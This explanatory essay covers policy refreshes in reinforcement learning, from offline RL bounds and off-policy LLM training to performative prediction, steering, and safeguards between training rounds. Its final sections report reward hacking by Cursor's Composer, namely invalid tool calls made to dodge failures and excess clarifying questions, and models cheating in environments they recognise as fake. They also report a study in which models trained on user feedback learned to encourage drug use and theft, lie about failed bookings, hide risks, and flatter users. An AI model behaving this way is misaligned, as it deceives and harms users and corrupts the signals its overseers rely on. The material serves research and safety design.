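With six or fewer deployments, any algorithm has at least an 18% chance of failing on some version of the problem. The steps of the proof give a stronger result for these numbers. If the path is random, there is at least a 90% chance that no episode has reached step 90 after ten deployments, and at least an 81% chance that the algorithm then picks the wrong final state. An algorithm that follows the known part of the path and then acts at random would find the whole path in about 20 deployments.

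Larger batches help very little, because collecting ten times as many episodes extends the search by only one step per deployment. An agent choosing at random would need around $10^{97}$ episodes to find the path in a single deployment. Deterministic policies make the problem harder because each one tests only one route. On a related version of the lock, an algorithm that uses only deterministic policies needs at least 446 deployments to bring its chance of failure below 10%, even with unlimited episodes in each.

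Real tasks can have a similar structure. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment in several stages, where patients who don't respond to the first may refuse to continue. In the video game Breakout, a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. But the difficulty disappears if someone who already knows the path gathers the first batch of data.

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only $H$ deployments, one for each step. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and that some policy can reach every direction in feature space reasonably often. The harder some directions are to reach, the larger the batches must be. For deterministic policies, they show that extra deployments can replace some of the data. With about $2dH$ deployments, where $d$ is now the number of features, their guarantee requires 16 times as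 much data per deployment when the permitted error is halved. With about $6dH$, it requires about five times as much.

Learning to control simulated robots takes far fewer policy refreshes than these worst cases suggest. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, note that a standard online learner changes its data-collecting policy between 100,000 and a million times on common robot tasks. Their method, BREMEN, learned to control four kinds of robot from scratch with 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 steps each. After each deployment, BREMEN trains several models to predict the robot's next state. It then trains a new policy to imitate the one that collected the latest data, and improves the new policy in small steps using experience simulated by the models.

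Existing offline methods often made little progress when the experimenters reran them after each deployment. BREMEN needed more data than the standard online learner to reach the same performance, so it saves refreshes partly by using more data. Matsushima and colleagues note that a single deployment is often enough if the policy collecting the data is already somewhat competent, but often not if it acts at random.

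### Training a language model on its older answers

A pretrained language model is already fairly competent, so it may need few refreshes. Engineers have a practical reason to find out how few are enough, because large training systems often generate answers on one set of machines and update the model on another, and waiting for the two to synchronize wastes time. The copy that generates answers therefore tends to lag behind the copy being trained. Even when both have the same parameters, software differences can make them assign different probabilities to the same text.

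Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, propose a method called OAPL that accepts this lag instead of trying to correct for it. Let $\beta$ be the lagged copy, which acts as a frozen collector, and $\pi$ the policy in training. OAPL starts from the objective

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \beta),$$

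where $x$ is a problem, $y$ an answer and $r$ its reward. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for diverging from the collector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy $\pi^*$ has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\beta(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \beta}\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

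The expectation in $V^*$ is over the collector's answers, so OAPL can estimate it from a group of $G$ logged answers to the same problem. Call this estimate $\hat V$. Training then becomes a regression that minimizes

$$\sum_x \sum_{i=1}^{G} \left( \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\beta(y_i \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y_i) - \hat V(x)\big) \right)^2.$$

After every $L$ updates, OAPL copies the trained parameters to the collector and throws away the old answers.

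Suppose the collector writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. With $\lambda = 1$, $\hat V$ is about 0.36. The regression target makes each correct answer about 1.9 times as likely and each wrong one about 0.7 times as likely, which raises the success rate from 25% to 48%. If training reached its target every time, two further refreshes would raise it to 71% and then 87%.

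A weaker penalty could achieve the same result with fewer refreshes. Each round multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\lambda}$, so four rounds at $\lambda = 1$ end at the same policy as one round at $\lambda = 1/4$. In this ideal case, refreshing has no advantage over weakening the penalty. With a finite number of answers, however, a refresh also supplies new examples, and more of them are correct because the collector has improved.

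Ritter and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in the estimate of $\hat V$ and 0.001 in the regression, whereas the ideal case uses the same value in both. The exact solution therefore no longer describes the target, and the penalty is much weaker than in the example. For a correct answer in a group with two successes, the regression target is now an increase of about 640 in the answer's log probability. Spread over 10,000 tokens, this increase would make each token about 7% more likely on average.

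For mathematics, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with OAPL and refreshed the collector every 50 updates. They compared it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method that makes the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. GRPO's data were never more than one update old, but OAPL did better on three sets of competition problems, whether the models had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. OAPL's answers also stayed more varied during training. It still learned stably when they refreshed the collector only every 100 updates.

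This is good evidence that a well-chosen method can learn from stale answers, but it doesn't show that staleness does no harm. The comparison changes both the loss function and the age of the data, and it includes no run of OAPL with fresh data. Ritter and colleagues also chose OAPL's penalty settings by trying several combinations on the task.

Their coding experiment came closer to offline learning. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight answers to every problem in a training set and dropped the problems it got wrong all eight times. They trained the model on this fixed dataset for one pass, or about 400 updates. The trained model then wrote answers to 4,000 of the problems, and they trained it for four more passes on those. The procedure used two fixed datasets and therefore one refresh.

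The result matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a model that other developers trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 generated answers and DeepCoder about 650,000, or about 580,000 if answers with a shorter length limit count as half. The comparison may slightly favor OAPL because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints on the test problems and used their own measurement of DeepCoder, which was lower than the published score of 60.6%.

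Dropping the unsolved problems also made the data unusually suitable. Every remaining problem had at least one correct answer among the eight, so the collector already covered good behavior. If the collector solves a problem one time in eight, a policy that keeps only its correct answers, in their original proportions, has a coverage ratio of 8. If it solves a problem one time in 1,000, a group of eight answers has less than a 1% chance of containing a correct one, so the problem almost certainly drops out. The experiment shows that one refresh can be enough to make a model more reliable at problems it sometimes solves, but not that one is enough to learn problems it almost never solves.

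### Do a model's own answers teach it more?

Research on human preferences had given a less favorable picture of fixed data. The original version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on a fixed collection of answer pairs, where a judge has preferred one answer in each pair. In 2024, Yunhao Tang and others linked its weaker results to the model's lack of exploration, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. Several teams then improved on the method by adding answers from the model being trained.

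Sun and colleagues tested whether such answers are always better. They trained three models in two rounds, using either a fixed public collection or the model's own answers in each round. The same automatic judge labeled every pair, so a difference in judges can't explain the results. The figures are the percentage of comparisons each model won against reference answers, adjusted for length.

| First round, then second round | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
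| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 25 | 8 | 6 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 28 | 24 | 6 |
| Fixed, then own | 41 | 33 | 5 |
| Own, then fixed | 36 | 22 | 6 |
| Own, then own | 45 | 19 | 6 |

Llama-3 did best when it trained on its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr did best when it trained on the fixed collection first and on its own answers afterward. Phi-2 barely changed under any schedule, and training on its own answers made it slightly worse in some.

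Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits more from high-quality ones. This fits the role of coverage, because a weak model rarely writes a good answer, so collecting more of its own answers adds little, however fresh they are. Once it has learned from better examples, its own answers become more useful. The experiment can't isolate the effect of freshness, though, because the two kinds of data also differ in variety and quality.

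A refresh is most valuable when the trained policy produces useful behavior that the old data lack. Until it does, engineers may do better to keep the collector frozen and add answers from a stronger model or a person, which also gives the learner no new influence over its data.

### Why some training collapses on stale data

GRPO and its close relatives handle stale answers much worse than OAPL does. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per batch of answers from 4 to 16 while keeping the total at 1,600 updates, so the number of batches fell from 400 to 100. Average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested. *BAPO* (2025) found that as data get staler under GRPO, the model's answers lose variety faster and training becomes less stable. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), repeated runs with different random seeds had nearly identical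 learning curves and all collapsed at the same batch of answers. This suggests that the training set-up, rather than chance, determined when they failed.

Part of the problem is how GRPO limits its updates. It weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under an older one. In the standard version, GRPO stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once the ratio falls below 0.8. Few tokens reach these limits when the data are fresh, but many do when the data are stale, and the model learns little from them.

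*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) relaxed the limits to a range of 0 to 5, which restored fast early learning but meant that training could collapse. The paper traces the collapse to wrong answers that contain a token the current model has already learned to avoid. The current model would be unlikely to write the text that follows that token, and training on that text further destabilizes the model.

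The remedy in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* keeps the wider limits but leaves out these later parts of wrong answers. It reuses each batch of answers heavily, so it spends far less time switching between generating answers and training on them. The paper reports that it matched or beat standard GRPO in about half the time across five models and several sets of mathematics problems.

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, likewise report that existing methods get worse or collapse on very stale data. Their alternative limits the second moment of the probability ratios, a measure of how widely they spread, and so excludes far fewer tokens. They report that, with data at least 256 updates old, it performed as well as training on fresh data for six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

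The loss function can also avoid the drifting ratio. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. The weights in its loss compare a target distribution with the collector, so they stay the same as the current policy changes. Training remained largely stable with 24 updates on each batch.

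OAPL's loss does contain the current policy, but the ratio appears inside a squared error instead of multiplying the update. For a single answer with advantage $a = r - \hat V$, gradient descent changes the log-probability in proportion to

$$a - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\beta(y \mid x)}.$$

At first the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the update follows the advantage. As a correct answer becomes more likely, the update that raises its probability weakens, and it reverses if the probability passes its target. The same happens in the other direction for a wrong answer. GRPO's limits can stop an update from moving the policy further, but they don't bring the policy back after it has gone too far. With $\lambda = 0.001$, however, OAPL's penalty has little effect until the policy has moved a long way, so the penalty alone may not explain why OAPL's training stayed stable.

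These results show that the number of updates is a poor measure of how stale data are. Hundreds of small, well-controlled updates may change a policy less than sixteen large ones. Engineers who want to minimize refreshes can track how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, for example by comparing the probabilities the two assign to the same answers, and refresh when the distance gets too large. They also need to check that the current data still contain enough examples of success, since keeping the loss stable doesn't add any.

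### Agents that take many steps

The language-model experiments above mostly use single answers to math problems, coding problems or written requests. An agent that operates a phone or a browser has to get through earlier screens before it sees later ones, so its task is closer to the combination lock. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. The agent completes the whole task on about 0.5% of attempts, so a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 4% of the time.

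If training on the easier parts of the task raises accuracy to 95% per step, a new group of eight has a 47% chance of containing a success. At 98%, the chance is 97%. A refresh at either point would give the learner examples of success that were almost absent from the first dataset. Pretraining helps because the agent doesn't start from random choices. Rewards for partial progress and tasks that allow recovery from mistakes also help.

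Engineers can further reduce the need for refreshes by starting some practice episodes partway through the task or by adding demonstrations of its later stages. Both provide data from unfamiliar states without requiring the agent to reach them on its own. If neither is possible, a long task may need several refreshes, and each lets what the agent has learned affect the next batch of data.

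## What does each policy refresh let back in?

Repeated policy refreshes turn training into a cycle of freezing a policy, gathering data, training a new policy and releasing it. The learner cannot affect its data within a round, but it can affect the next round's data, because the policy it learns will gather that data. If a news site's new recommender drives moderate readers away, they will be missing from the next log, even though no policy gathered data while it was being trained.

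A refresh therefore lets the learner influence its later data, but does not automatically reward it for doing so. Each training round scores policies on data that already exist, so the steering term in that round's objective is still zero. Whether the whole series of rounds rewards steering depends on what engineers carry over from one round to the next.

### Drift without steering

The standard theory of this cycle comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later survey builds on. Perdomo and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which engineers fit each new model to the data that the last one produced. They point out that in reinforcement learning this is a form of off-policy learning, because the agent collects a batch of data under one policy and then finds the best policy for that batch offline.

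A small example separates the two ways in which such a cycle can change people. Suppose a news site chooses a number θ, which is how prominently it features celebrity news. If readers' average interest in the topic is $z$, the site's score is

$$\theta z - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2,$$

where the second term is the cost of crowding out other stories. For any fixed $z$, the best choice is $\theta = z$. But featuring the topic also makes readers more interested in it, so that $z = 1 + 0.25\,\theta$ on average.

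The site starts with no celebrity news. Its first log shows an interest of 1, so training chooses θ = 1. This raises interest to 1.25, so the next round chooses 1.25, and the one after that 1.3125. The sequence settles at 1.33. A learner that counted its own effect on readers would instead maximize

$$\theta(1 + 0.25\,\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 = \theta - \tfrac{1}{4}\theta^2,$$

and choose θ = 2.

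| Policy | θ | Interest it produces | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First release | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Where retraining settles | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Best once its effect on readers counts | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

Retraining makes readers' interest *drift* upward by a third, although no round of training favors a policy because it would raise interest. *Steering* would raise interest by half. At θ = 1.33, the learning term of the gradient is zero and the steering term is 0.33, but retraining never calculates the steering term. If engineers started the site at θ = 2, retraining would lower θ to 1.5, then to 1.375, and then closer to 1.33.

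The policy at 1.33 is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best policy for the data its own deployment produces. The policy at 2 is *performatively optimal*, meaning it scores best when the score includes its effect on the data.

Drift can change an audience more than steering would. Suppose readers tire of celebrity news, so that their interest is $z = 1 - 0.25\,\theta$. Retraining then settles at θ = 0.8 and lowers interest to 0.8. A learner that accounted for its effect on interest would choose θ = 0.67 and lower interest only to 0.83. Engineers who have ruled out steering therefore still don't know how much their system has changed its audience.

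Another example from Perdomo and colleagues resembles the recommender that Krueger and colleagues worried about. Suppose one type of reader clicks on 70% of articles and another on 30%. The site predicts a click rate of 50% plus θ for the first type and 50% minus θ for the second, and its predictions raise the first type's real rate by 0.2θ and lower the second's by the same amount. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which are correct. A learner that accounted for this effect when minimizing its squared error would predict 83% and 17%, although the real rates would be 77% and 23%. These predictions would be too extreme, but their total error would be slightly lower because readers with more extreme habits are easier to predict.

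### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove a condition under which retraining reaches a single stable model. It involves three numbers. One is ε, the measure of how strongly the data respond to the model, which is called the *sensitivity*. The *strong convexity* $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The *smoothness* $L$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Retraining settles if

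$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{L}.$$

A change in the model moves the data by at most ε times as much, and a change in the data moves the best model by at most $L/m$ times as much. If the product $\varepsilon L/m$ is below 1, each correction is smaller than the last. In the celebrity news example, $m$ and $L$ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round cuts the distance from the stable policy to a quarter. If interest rose by 1.2θ instead of 0.25θ, retraining would choose 1, then 2.2, then 3.64, and the values would keep growing.

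Retraining can also fail when people respond abruptly. For example, a navigation app might predict a road's congestion on a scale from 0 to 1. If the app predicts at least 0.5, drivers avoid the road and it stays empty. If it predicts less, they all take the road and it jams. Each retraining fits the last outcome, so the app's predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

The condition guarantees convergence but can be stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants, who respond by adjusting three of their ten recorded features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but did not converge when they responded strongly. Retraining with only one gradient step per round also converged when responses were weak, even though none of the response strengths tested met the condition that would have guaranteed it.

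A policy can be stable even if it has changed its audience. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because no other model does better on the data that a stable model produces. Engineers can test for stability by retraining on current data and checking whether anything improves. The site would pass this test at θ = 1.33, but its current data would not show that readers' interest used to be 1.

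Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasize in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can also be far from optimal. The gap depends partly on the sensitivity $\varepsilon$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is at most a distance $2 L_z \varepsilon / m$ from an optimal one, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss itself changes with the data. A learner therefore has little to gain by steering people when they barely respond to the system.

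### Policies that change their environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends this theory to policies whose deployment changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities. Let $V(\pi, M_{\pi'})$ be the return that policy $\pi$ earns in the environment that has responded to policy $\pi'$. A policy $\pi_S$ is stable if no other policy earns a higher return in $M_{\pi_S}$. An optimal policy maximizes $V(\pi, M_\pi)$, which takes into account how the environment changes with the policy.

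The two can differ even when there is only one state. Suppose a policy takes action A with probability θ and action B otherwise, where A's reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ and B's is 0.5 + 0.2θ. A policy that takes A a quarter of the time earns 0.525 on average. But in that policy's data, A earns 0.45 and B earns 0.55, so retraining switches entirely to B. Both rewards then become 0.5, which lowers the average from 0.525 to 0.5.

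To guarantee that retraining settles, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of $d(s,a)^2$, where $d(s,a)$ is the discounted time the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty encourages the policy to spread its time evenly, so the best policy changes less when the environment changes. With $S$ states, and sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for transitions, their theorem requires

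$$\lambda > \frac{12\, S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

For five states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, λ must be above 360,000. If no reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, while with four actions the penalty is at least 900,000. The guarantee therefore covers a learner that almost ignores its reward. This is a worst-case bound, and retraining may well settle with a much weaker penalty, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

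Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, prove a similar result for environments whose very many states can be described by a limited number of features. There, the sensitivity of the transitions must also be below a fixed limit, because a stronger penalty alone is not enough. They note that ordinary offline reinforcement learning assumes that deploying a policy does not change the environment.

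Each round is still an offline learning problem, because the learner's only data on the changed environment comes from the policy that engineers have just released. Coverage can therefore fail again in every round. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) suggest mixing some random exploration into each released policy to maintain coverage. They also study data that an adversary has partly corrupted, such as a recommender's log that contains fake accounts. Their method still gets close to a stable policy, with an error that grows with the square root of the corrupted share. Unlike training on a single old log, each refresh gives outsiders a new opportunity to tamper with the data.

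In an experiment in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025), 401 rounds of retraining left the starting policy unchanged. The simulated environment has five states and four actions, and the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. The starting policy picks all four actions equally often, so each earns 1/4 and none looks better than another, which makes the policy stable under retraining. A policy that always took the same action in a given state would earn 1 per step, but data from the starting policy cannot show this.

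Chen and Huang's algorithm moved away from the starting policy and converged on better ones. It makes small random changes to the current policy, measures how well each altered policy does in the environment that policy produces, and moves in the direction that helped. The algorithm therefore steers the environment by design, and Chen and Huang prove that it finds an optimal policy under certain conditions. With 1,000 pairs of altered policies per round, the experiment needed about 800,000 measurements. This is feasible in a simulator, but a company could not release 800,000 versions of a recommender and wait for its readers to respond to each.

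A random mixture of policies can be stable even when no single policy is. For example, the navigation app could predict 0.49 on half of all days and 0.5 on the other half. The road would then jam half the time, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on the resulting data. Mandal (2026) recounts in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that Farina and Perdomo proved such stable mixtures exist for prediction problems, however abruptly people respond. Mandal proves that this does not always hold in reinforcement learning. Training can always reach a mixture that looks best in the situations its own policies visit. But in some environments, every mixture does clearly worse than some other policy that would reach different situations, so more refreshes cannot produce a stable mixture there.

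### How drift becomes steering

Ordinary retraining scores every candidate policy on data from the previous policy. Drift becomes steering when engineers, or an algorithm, instead compare policies by how well each does on the data it produced itself. *Performative Power* (2022) similarly distinguishes optimizing on historical data from optimizing over counterfactuals, meaning the data that would exist if the company released a different model.

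Pooling data across rounds can lead to this comparison by accident. After three releases at θ = 0, 1 and 1.25, the news site has average scores of 0, 0.75 and 0.86. If its engineers fit a quadratic curve that predicts the score from θ, they will recover $\theta - \theta^2/4$ exactly. The curve peaks at θ = 2, so three ordinary releases provide enough data to learn how to steer the site's readers.

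The same records would not reward steering if the learner treated the interest recorded in each round as fixed and calculated which θ would have scored best on average. It would then choose 1.19, the average interest over the three rounds. The problem arises when the learner uses θ as a proxy for the audience that θ produced, just as cooperative moves were a proxy for earlier cooperation in the pooled prisoner's dilemma logs. Researchers also deliberately use several releases to learn about steering. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) describes a 2021 method that deploys random models to estimate how people respond, then accounts for that response when optimizing a model.

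Choosing policies by their later live performance has the same effect. The table compares the stable policy with the optimal one in three tests:

| Audience for the test | Score of θ = 1.33 | Score of θ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both face readers with an interest of 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Both face readers with an interest of 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Each faces the readers it has influenced | 0.89 | 1.00 |

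The stable policy wins whenever both policies face the same readers, but loses when each faces the readers it has influenced.

Engineers can select for steering even if they never compare policies directly. Suppose each round of training chooses $\theta = cz$, where $c$ is a setting that makes the site bolder or more cautious. Retraining settles at 1.33 with $c = 1$ and at 2 with $c = 4/3$. Engineers who try several settings for a few months each, and keep the one with the best final results, will choose 4/3. In every round, that setting produces a policy that is worse for the data it trained on, and it gets the best final results only because of how it changes readers between rounds. The same kind of outer loop made myopic agents cooperate under population-based training.

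Objectives that span several rounds reward steering openly. Suppose the site's choice of θ affects readers' interest in the next round, and the learner counts future rounds with a discount factor of γ. It then settles at

$$\theta = \frac{1}{0.75 - 0.25\gamma},$$

which is 1.33 when γ is 0, 1.90 when γ is 0.9 and 2 when γ is 1. A company could create such an objective without thinking of it as one, for example by rewarding its recommender for subscriptions that readers renew six months later. The learner would still need evidence of how its choices affect later interest, but after a few refreshes the logs would contain some.

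### Safeguards between rounds

Engineers can't reset an audience or a market between rounds, so they need other ways to limit what passes from one round to the next.

As a safeguard, engineers can keep each round's data separate, either by recording which policy produced each example and comparing actions only within a round, or by discarding old data at every refresh, as OAPL does with its old answers. This prevents the learner from crediting an action with the audience that an earlier policy built. But it leaves less data for each round, and it does not stop drift. It also does not undo choices that engineers made because of earlier results, such as the setting $c = 4/3$, which would remain even if they deleted every log.

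Separating data by policy may be enough when several rounds share one policy. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024), the environment adjusts gradually, so its current state depends on both the latest policy and its own previous state. Rank and colleagues keep each policy in place for several rounds, then train on the data from all those rounds. This reduced the number of examples needed per round, and in their simulations their method settled faster than methods that used only the latest round. Because the pooled data come from one policy, the learner can't mistake a difference between two policies' audiences for a difference in the merits of their actions. It could still be misled if that policy's own actions changed along with the environment.

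Engineers can also hold out a group of users, always serve them with a frozen policy, and train only on their data. The learner's releases then no longer affect its training data, provided nothing leaks between the groups, for example through writers whose articles both groups read. In the celebrity news example, interest in the held-out group stays at 1, so training keeps producing θ = 1. The other readers' interest rises to 1.25, where θ = 1 scores 0.75 and the best θ would score 0.78, so the site loses a little performance by breaking the loop.

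Even if engineers don't train on a held-out group, comparing it with everyone else shows how far the others have drifted, which retraining data alone can't show. But the comparison also measures the effect that a steering learner would need to know, so engineers should keep the comparison out of the training data and out of decisions about which policy to release. The group also provides no data on situations that only newer policies reach, and its members are stuck with an old service.

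Refreshing the policy less often reduces drift only modestly. Suppose readers' interest moves halfway toward its new level each week. If the site refreshes its policy weekly, interest rises by 0.31 in six weeks. If it releases θ = 1 and keeps that policy for all six weeks, interest still rises by 0.25. Most of the drift comes from the first release, so skipping the five later refreshes prevents only about a fifth of it. After enough rounds, both schedules end at the same stable policy.

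Long intervals can make steering more attractive if engineers use the whole interval as a live test. Suppose θ = 1.33 and θ = 2 serve separate groups of readers who all start with an interest of 1.33. In the first week, θ = 2 scores lower. By the third week it has raised its readers' interest enough to score higher, and after six weeks its total is higher too. A short test would have favored the stable policy, θ = 1.33. But short intervals encouraged cooperation in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, where the benefit of cooperating arrived on the next step. The safest interval therefore depends on how quickly people respond. Engineers can avoid much of this problem by refreshing rarely and comparing candidates in brief tests on a shared audience.

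Another option is to rotate candidates among audiences. Krueger and colleagues rotated more learners than there were steps between selections, so no learner returned before the next selection to an environment it had altered. The benefits of each learner's actions went to its rivals. Cooperation still reached 20% in one setting, with ten learners and selection after every step. The method also assumes that the environments don't influence one another, which is hard to ensure when readers share articles.

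Refreshes also weaken the protection that comes from keeping a policy close to its collector. Suppose training adds a penalty of half the squared distance between the new θ and the last one. The site then changes more slowly but still ends at 1.33, because each refresh moves the penalty's reference point. If the reference point stays at the original policy, θ = 0, then θ stops at 0.57 and interest rises only to 1.14. A fixed reference policy can therefore limit the total drift over any number of refreshes, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

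## What has happened in systems that retrain on their own users' feedback?

Several companies repeatedly release a model, log how people respond to it and train the next version on the results. Their accounts, and one set of experiments with simulated users, contain many examples of reward hacking within a single conversation or task. No one has shown, in the cases reported here, that a learner gave up reward in one round to do better in a later one. Some of these systems could still reward such behavior, mostly through how companies choose which version to keep.

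### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in model, Composer, that edits a programmer's files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' responses. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns the responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then releases the new version unless that version does significantly worse on Cursor's own tests. A cycle takes about five hours, so running cycles back to back would produce about 1,750 updates a year.

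Cursor checked the results with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. For Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not report margins of error.

Composer also learned at least two ways to exploit its rewards. The first involved *tool calls*, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

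No update ever rewarded a broken call directly, because Cursor threw those examples away. A simple policy-gradient model shows how the habit could grow anyway. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at some hard task 20% of the time, so that a real attempt earns −0.6 on average. Let $p$ be the probability that it makes a real attempt instead of a broken call. If training discards the broken calls, the average update is

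$$-0.6\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta},$$

which lowers $p$. Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as negative examples. If each one earns −1, the average update becomes

$$-0.6\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial (1-p)}{\partial \theta} = 0.4\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta},$$

and $p$ rises.

In this case the learner affected which of its own episodes Cursor trained on. It did not make later tasks easier, so this was reward hacking within an episode, not steering. Collecting data with a frozen policy would not necessarily have prevented it. If engineers deleted the broken calls from that policy's log, the failed attempts would remain, and a policy gradient with the usual corrections would still discourage the learner from trying.

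In the second exploit, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask some questions, since users' requests can be ambiguous, but the reward never began to favor editing again, no matter how rarely Composer edited. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

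When Composer asked a question instead of making a risky edit, it immediately avoided a penalty, so it was not acting to increase its reward in later episodes. Asking looks a little like cross-episode behavior because it can move the edit to a later turn.

Jackson and colleagues want training data to come from the current model or one very close to it. User rewards are noisy even then, and the researchers expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. This is plausible for anything people tire of. If users like the model asking a few more questions but are annoyed by many more, only fresh data will show when it has started asking too many. OAPL learned well from stale answers, but these were answers to math and coding problems, whose correct solutions stay the same. Even fresh data could not correct a reward that kept favoring questions.

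The Cursor team also argues that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, but people with work to finish are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models also sometimes recognize a fake environment and try tricks there to get more reward.

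The argument is strongest when users soon notice a failure, as a programmer does when code won't run, and weaker when they notice nothing or like what the model is doing. Even at Cursor, the company caught the excess of clarifying questions through its own monitoring.

Composer has cross-episode influence because its edits stay in the files that later versions work on. The state in which one version leaves those files could make its successors' tasks easier or harder. Jackson and colleagues do not report testing whether training rewards this influence. It could matter more in future, since they plan to learn from longer tasks and to tailor models to particular organizations, whose codebases would recur across training rounds.

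### Manipulation of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a similar cycle with simulated users, partly because experimenting on real people would have been costly and ethically difficult. In each round, the current model, usually a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, held a batch of conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In place of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. They trained the model on these examples for one pass, then used the new model for the next batch.

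Each round was therefore a small offline learning problem in which a fixed policy collected the data, and the updated policy replaced it afterward. The experimenters had generated about 130,000 opening situations in advance, and none appeared twice. Nothing the model did to one user could change who came next, so the experiment could reveal manipulation within a conversation but not steering across episodes.

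The model learned to manipulate users in all four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What the model learned |
| --- | --- |
| Therapy | To encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted approval for it |
| Booking a ticket or table | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky activity | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
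| Politics | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

The policy refreshes helped the model find these exploits. The original model rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations, and training relied on random variation to produce higher-scoring replies. When a slightly more indulgent reply scored well, the next batch contained more replies like it, some of them more extreme. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds.

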